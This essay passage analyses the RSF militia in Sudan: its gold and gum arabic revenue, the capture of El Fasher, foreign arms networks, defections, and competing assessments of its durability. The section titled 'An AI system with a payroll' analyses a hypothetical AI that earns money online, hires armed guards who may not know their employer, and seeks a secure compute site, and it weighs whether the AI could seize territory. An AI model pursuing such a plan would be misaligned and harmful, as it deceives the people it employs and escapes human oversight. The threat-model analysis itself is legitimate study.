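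The RSF also kept only part of that money. An estimate of $860 million for 10 tonnes works out to $86 a gram, but 21-carat gold sold inside Sudan for $55 to $60 a gram in October 2024. Miners, traders and smugglers would have taken a share. The RSF runs some mines itself, and elsewhere it makes miners accept its protection and sell through its channels.

Much of its other income came from looting. Before the war, Sudan supplied 70 to 80 percent of the world's exports of crude gum arabic, a tree sap used in soft drinks and medicines. Between January and June 2024 the RSF looted at least 3,700 tonnes of it, which fighters received in place of salaries. In May 2025 it apparently emptied the stores at al-Nuhud, a major trading centre in West Kordofan. A stationary bandit would have taxed the trade instead. The RSF does levy informal taxes along the trade routes, so it isn't purely a roving bandit.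 But Mailey argues in *Sudan’s storm of Typhon* that it survives more by profiting from disorder than by winning battles.

The RSF captured El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur outside its control, on about 26 October 2025 after an 18-month siege. The UN Human Rights Council's *Sudan* (2026) describes mass killings there that investigators considered indicators of a "genocidal path". The capture left the RSF holding all five state capitals in Darfur, which covers about a quarter of Sudan. But fewer than 70,000 people remain in El Fasher, which once held more than a million, according to Diarra's *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan* (2026). The RSF therefore gained very few people to tax from its greatest territorial success of the war.

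A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that a network of companies in several countries had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel, including Colombian contractors who worked on drones. Mcneil (2026) writes in *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan* that people and companies linked to the United Arab Emirates played a significant role, though the UAE denies giving military aid.

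How much AI the RSF's drones use is unclear. Some imported drones may use it to navigate or recognize targets, but AI probably had little effect on which side held each city. JURIST's *UN Fact-Finding Mission warns foreign support is fueling Sudan’s war* (2026) explains that the army also gets drones and long-range weapons from abroad. These weapons therefore gave the RSF no lasting advantage, and it still needed a long siege to take El Fasher. Drones have been much less effective at gaining ground than at killing people. Le Poidevin's *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026) reports that drone strikes by the two sides killed more than 1,000 people in the first five months of 2026.

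In July 2025 the RSF and its allies declared a rival government, known as Tasees, in the Darfur city of Nyala. The UN Security Council and the African Union both rejected it within weeks. A year later Tasees was still taking its own diplomatic positions, including support for a truce (Amgad, 2026, *UN condemns RSF escalation around El Obeid as Tasees backs ceasefire*). The army had retaken Khartoum in 2025, and the RSF thereby lost its best chance of capturing the existing state the way HTS did.

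The army has also been advancing since July 2026. It broke the RSF's siege of El Obeid, the main city of North Kordofan, and by 17 November it was about 60 kilometres from al-Nuhud, according to Global Rift's *Sudan's Army Is Winning Back Kordofan. Peace Is No Closer* (2026). The army is trying to reopen the main highway to Darfur, according to Sudans Post's *Territorial Control Map* (2026). But the RSF is gaining ground in the south-east. In August it said it had taken Al Kurmuk, near the Ethiopian border. *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) interprets the fighting there as an attempt to make the army spread its forces.

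The RSF's own commanders may be a bigger problem. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) reports that senior officers have been changing sides almost every week, often with hundreds of fighters, to take advantage of an amnesty. Those who left in November included the chief of staff of the RSF's administration and support department and the head of its counterintelligence. An armed group can replace fighters fairly easily, but it would need people like these officers to run a government. Cameron Hudson, a former US official who follows Sudan, attributes the defections to the RSF being a largely tribal alliance held together by money. ABC News still considers the RSF far from defeated.

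### An AI system with a payroll

The third actor is an AI system that earns money online and pays people to work for it in a district where the government has few police or officials. Suppose it wants land for a secure computer site and a power supply. Some of its employees might not know they work for an AI.

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Setting | Weak government nearby, but inside someone else's internationally protected borders |
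| Ground | Held entirely by armed people on its payroll |
| Revenue | Online income, with none from the district at first |
| Speed | Could hire quickly, but would earn loyalty slowly |
| People | Needs guards, technicians and local leaders for everything physical |
| Outside response | Other states and companies could cut off its money if they identified it |
| Verdict | Might buy protection for a site, but would probably not come to rule the district |

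Money would be the easiest condition to meet. At the wages HTS paid, 1,000 fighters would cost between $1.2 million and $3.6 million a year, which a modest online business could cover. Unlike HTS and the RSF, the system could therefore pay its forces without first taking anything from the inhabitants. A weak government might also tolerate the arrangement for a while, particularly if its own officials benefited.

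Becoming a ruler is harder. Suppose the local commander collects $500,000 a month in taxes and spends $300,000 on his men and on running the district. The other $200,000 could go to the system, but the commander has the weapons and knows the taxpayers, so he can keep the money unless the system can replace him or offers him something worth more than $200,000 a month. If it pays him that much to stay loyal, it loses money on the district and the extraction-coercion cycle never starts.

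This actor would most likely fail to keep its armed employees obedient when they could gain more by taking over. Human rulers have the same problem, and the two real cases suggest how difficult it is. HTS dealt with it by defeating its rivals and training their men together under leaders who lived among them. The RSF relied more on pay and tribal ties, but its counterintelligence chief defected even though he came from Hemedti's own tribe. An AI system would have no relatives in the district and no shared history with its fighters, and it couldn't be present when a commander was deciding whether to obey.

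It would still have some advantages over a human employer. It could pay everyone on time, keep accurate accounts and have no family to favour, whereas one RSF commander who left in October accused Hemedti of concentrating power among his relatives. If each commander expected the others to stay loyal for these reasons, none could safely rebel alone. Commanders usually take years to develop such confidence, and they could lose it after one missed payment.

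A missed payment is likely if banks or cloud companies identify the system and cut off its online income. HTS could survive without al-Qaeda's donors because its own men controlled a border crossing. This actor could fall back on local revenue only if it had already solved the problem of the commander.

The verdict would change if machines could guard, supply and repair the site without people, because the system would no longer have to rely on armed guards. The system might also last longer behind a local leader who had his own followers, but he could drop it once he no longer needed its money or advice. Either way, the system might get a secure site without governing anyone. That could be dangerous in other ways, but it isn't territorial power as bellicist theory describes it.

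### One case, two verdicts

Two careful assessors could agree on every date and front line in Sudan and still disagree about the RSF. One might conclude that it is becoming a durable, unrecognized state, because it holds most of Darfur, has gold and foreign suppliers, and can still attack near Ethiopia while it retreats in Kordofan. The other might conclude that it is an armed business that lives on loot and foreign support and will shrink when either runs out.

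Two assessors may disagree only about how much gold is produced. Suppose the RSF has 100,000 fighters and pays each $200 a month, or $240 million a year in total. The first assessor accepts the UN estimate of 10 tonnes and assumes that the RSF keeps half the value, or $430 million. That covers the fighters' pay and leaves $190 million for everything else. The second assessor thinks production is closer to 3 tonnes because mining at Jebel Amer has nearly stopped. Half the value of 3 tonnes is $129 million, which covers little more than half of the pay.

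Deciding between the two assessors requires knowing how much money the RSF itself keeps from the areas it controls, and whether enough of it reaches the fighters to pay them without foreign help. The defections can't settle the matter, because commanders leave both when their pay stops and when they expect to lose. The size of the RSF's territory can't either, since much of it may produce little revenue. The use of looted gum arabic as pay in 2024 supports the second assessor's view, although the RSF has taken more of Darfur since then. If an important foreign supplier withdrew and fighters still received regular wages a year later, the first assessor would probably be right.
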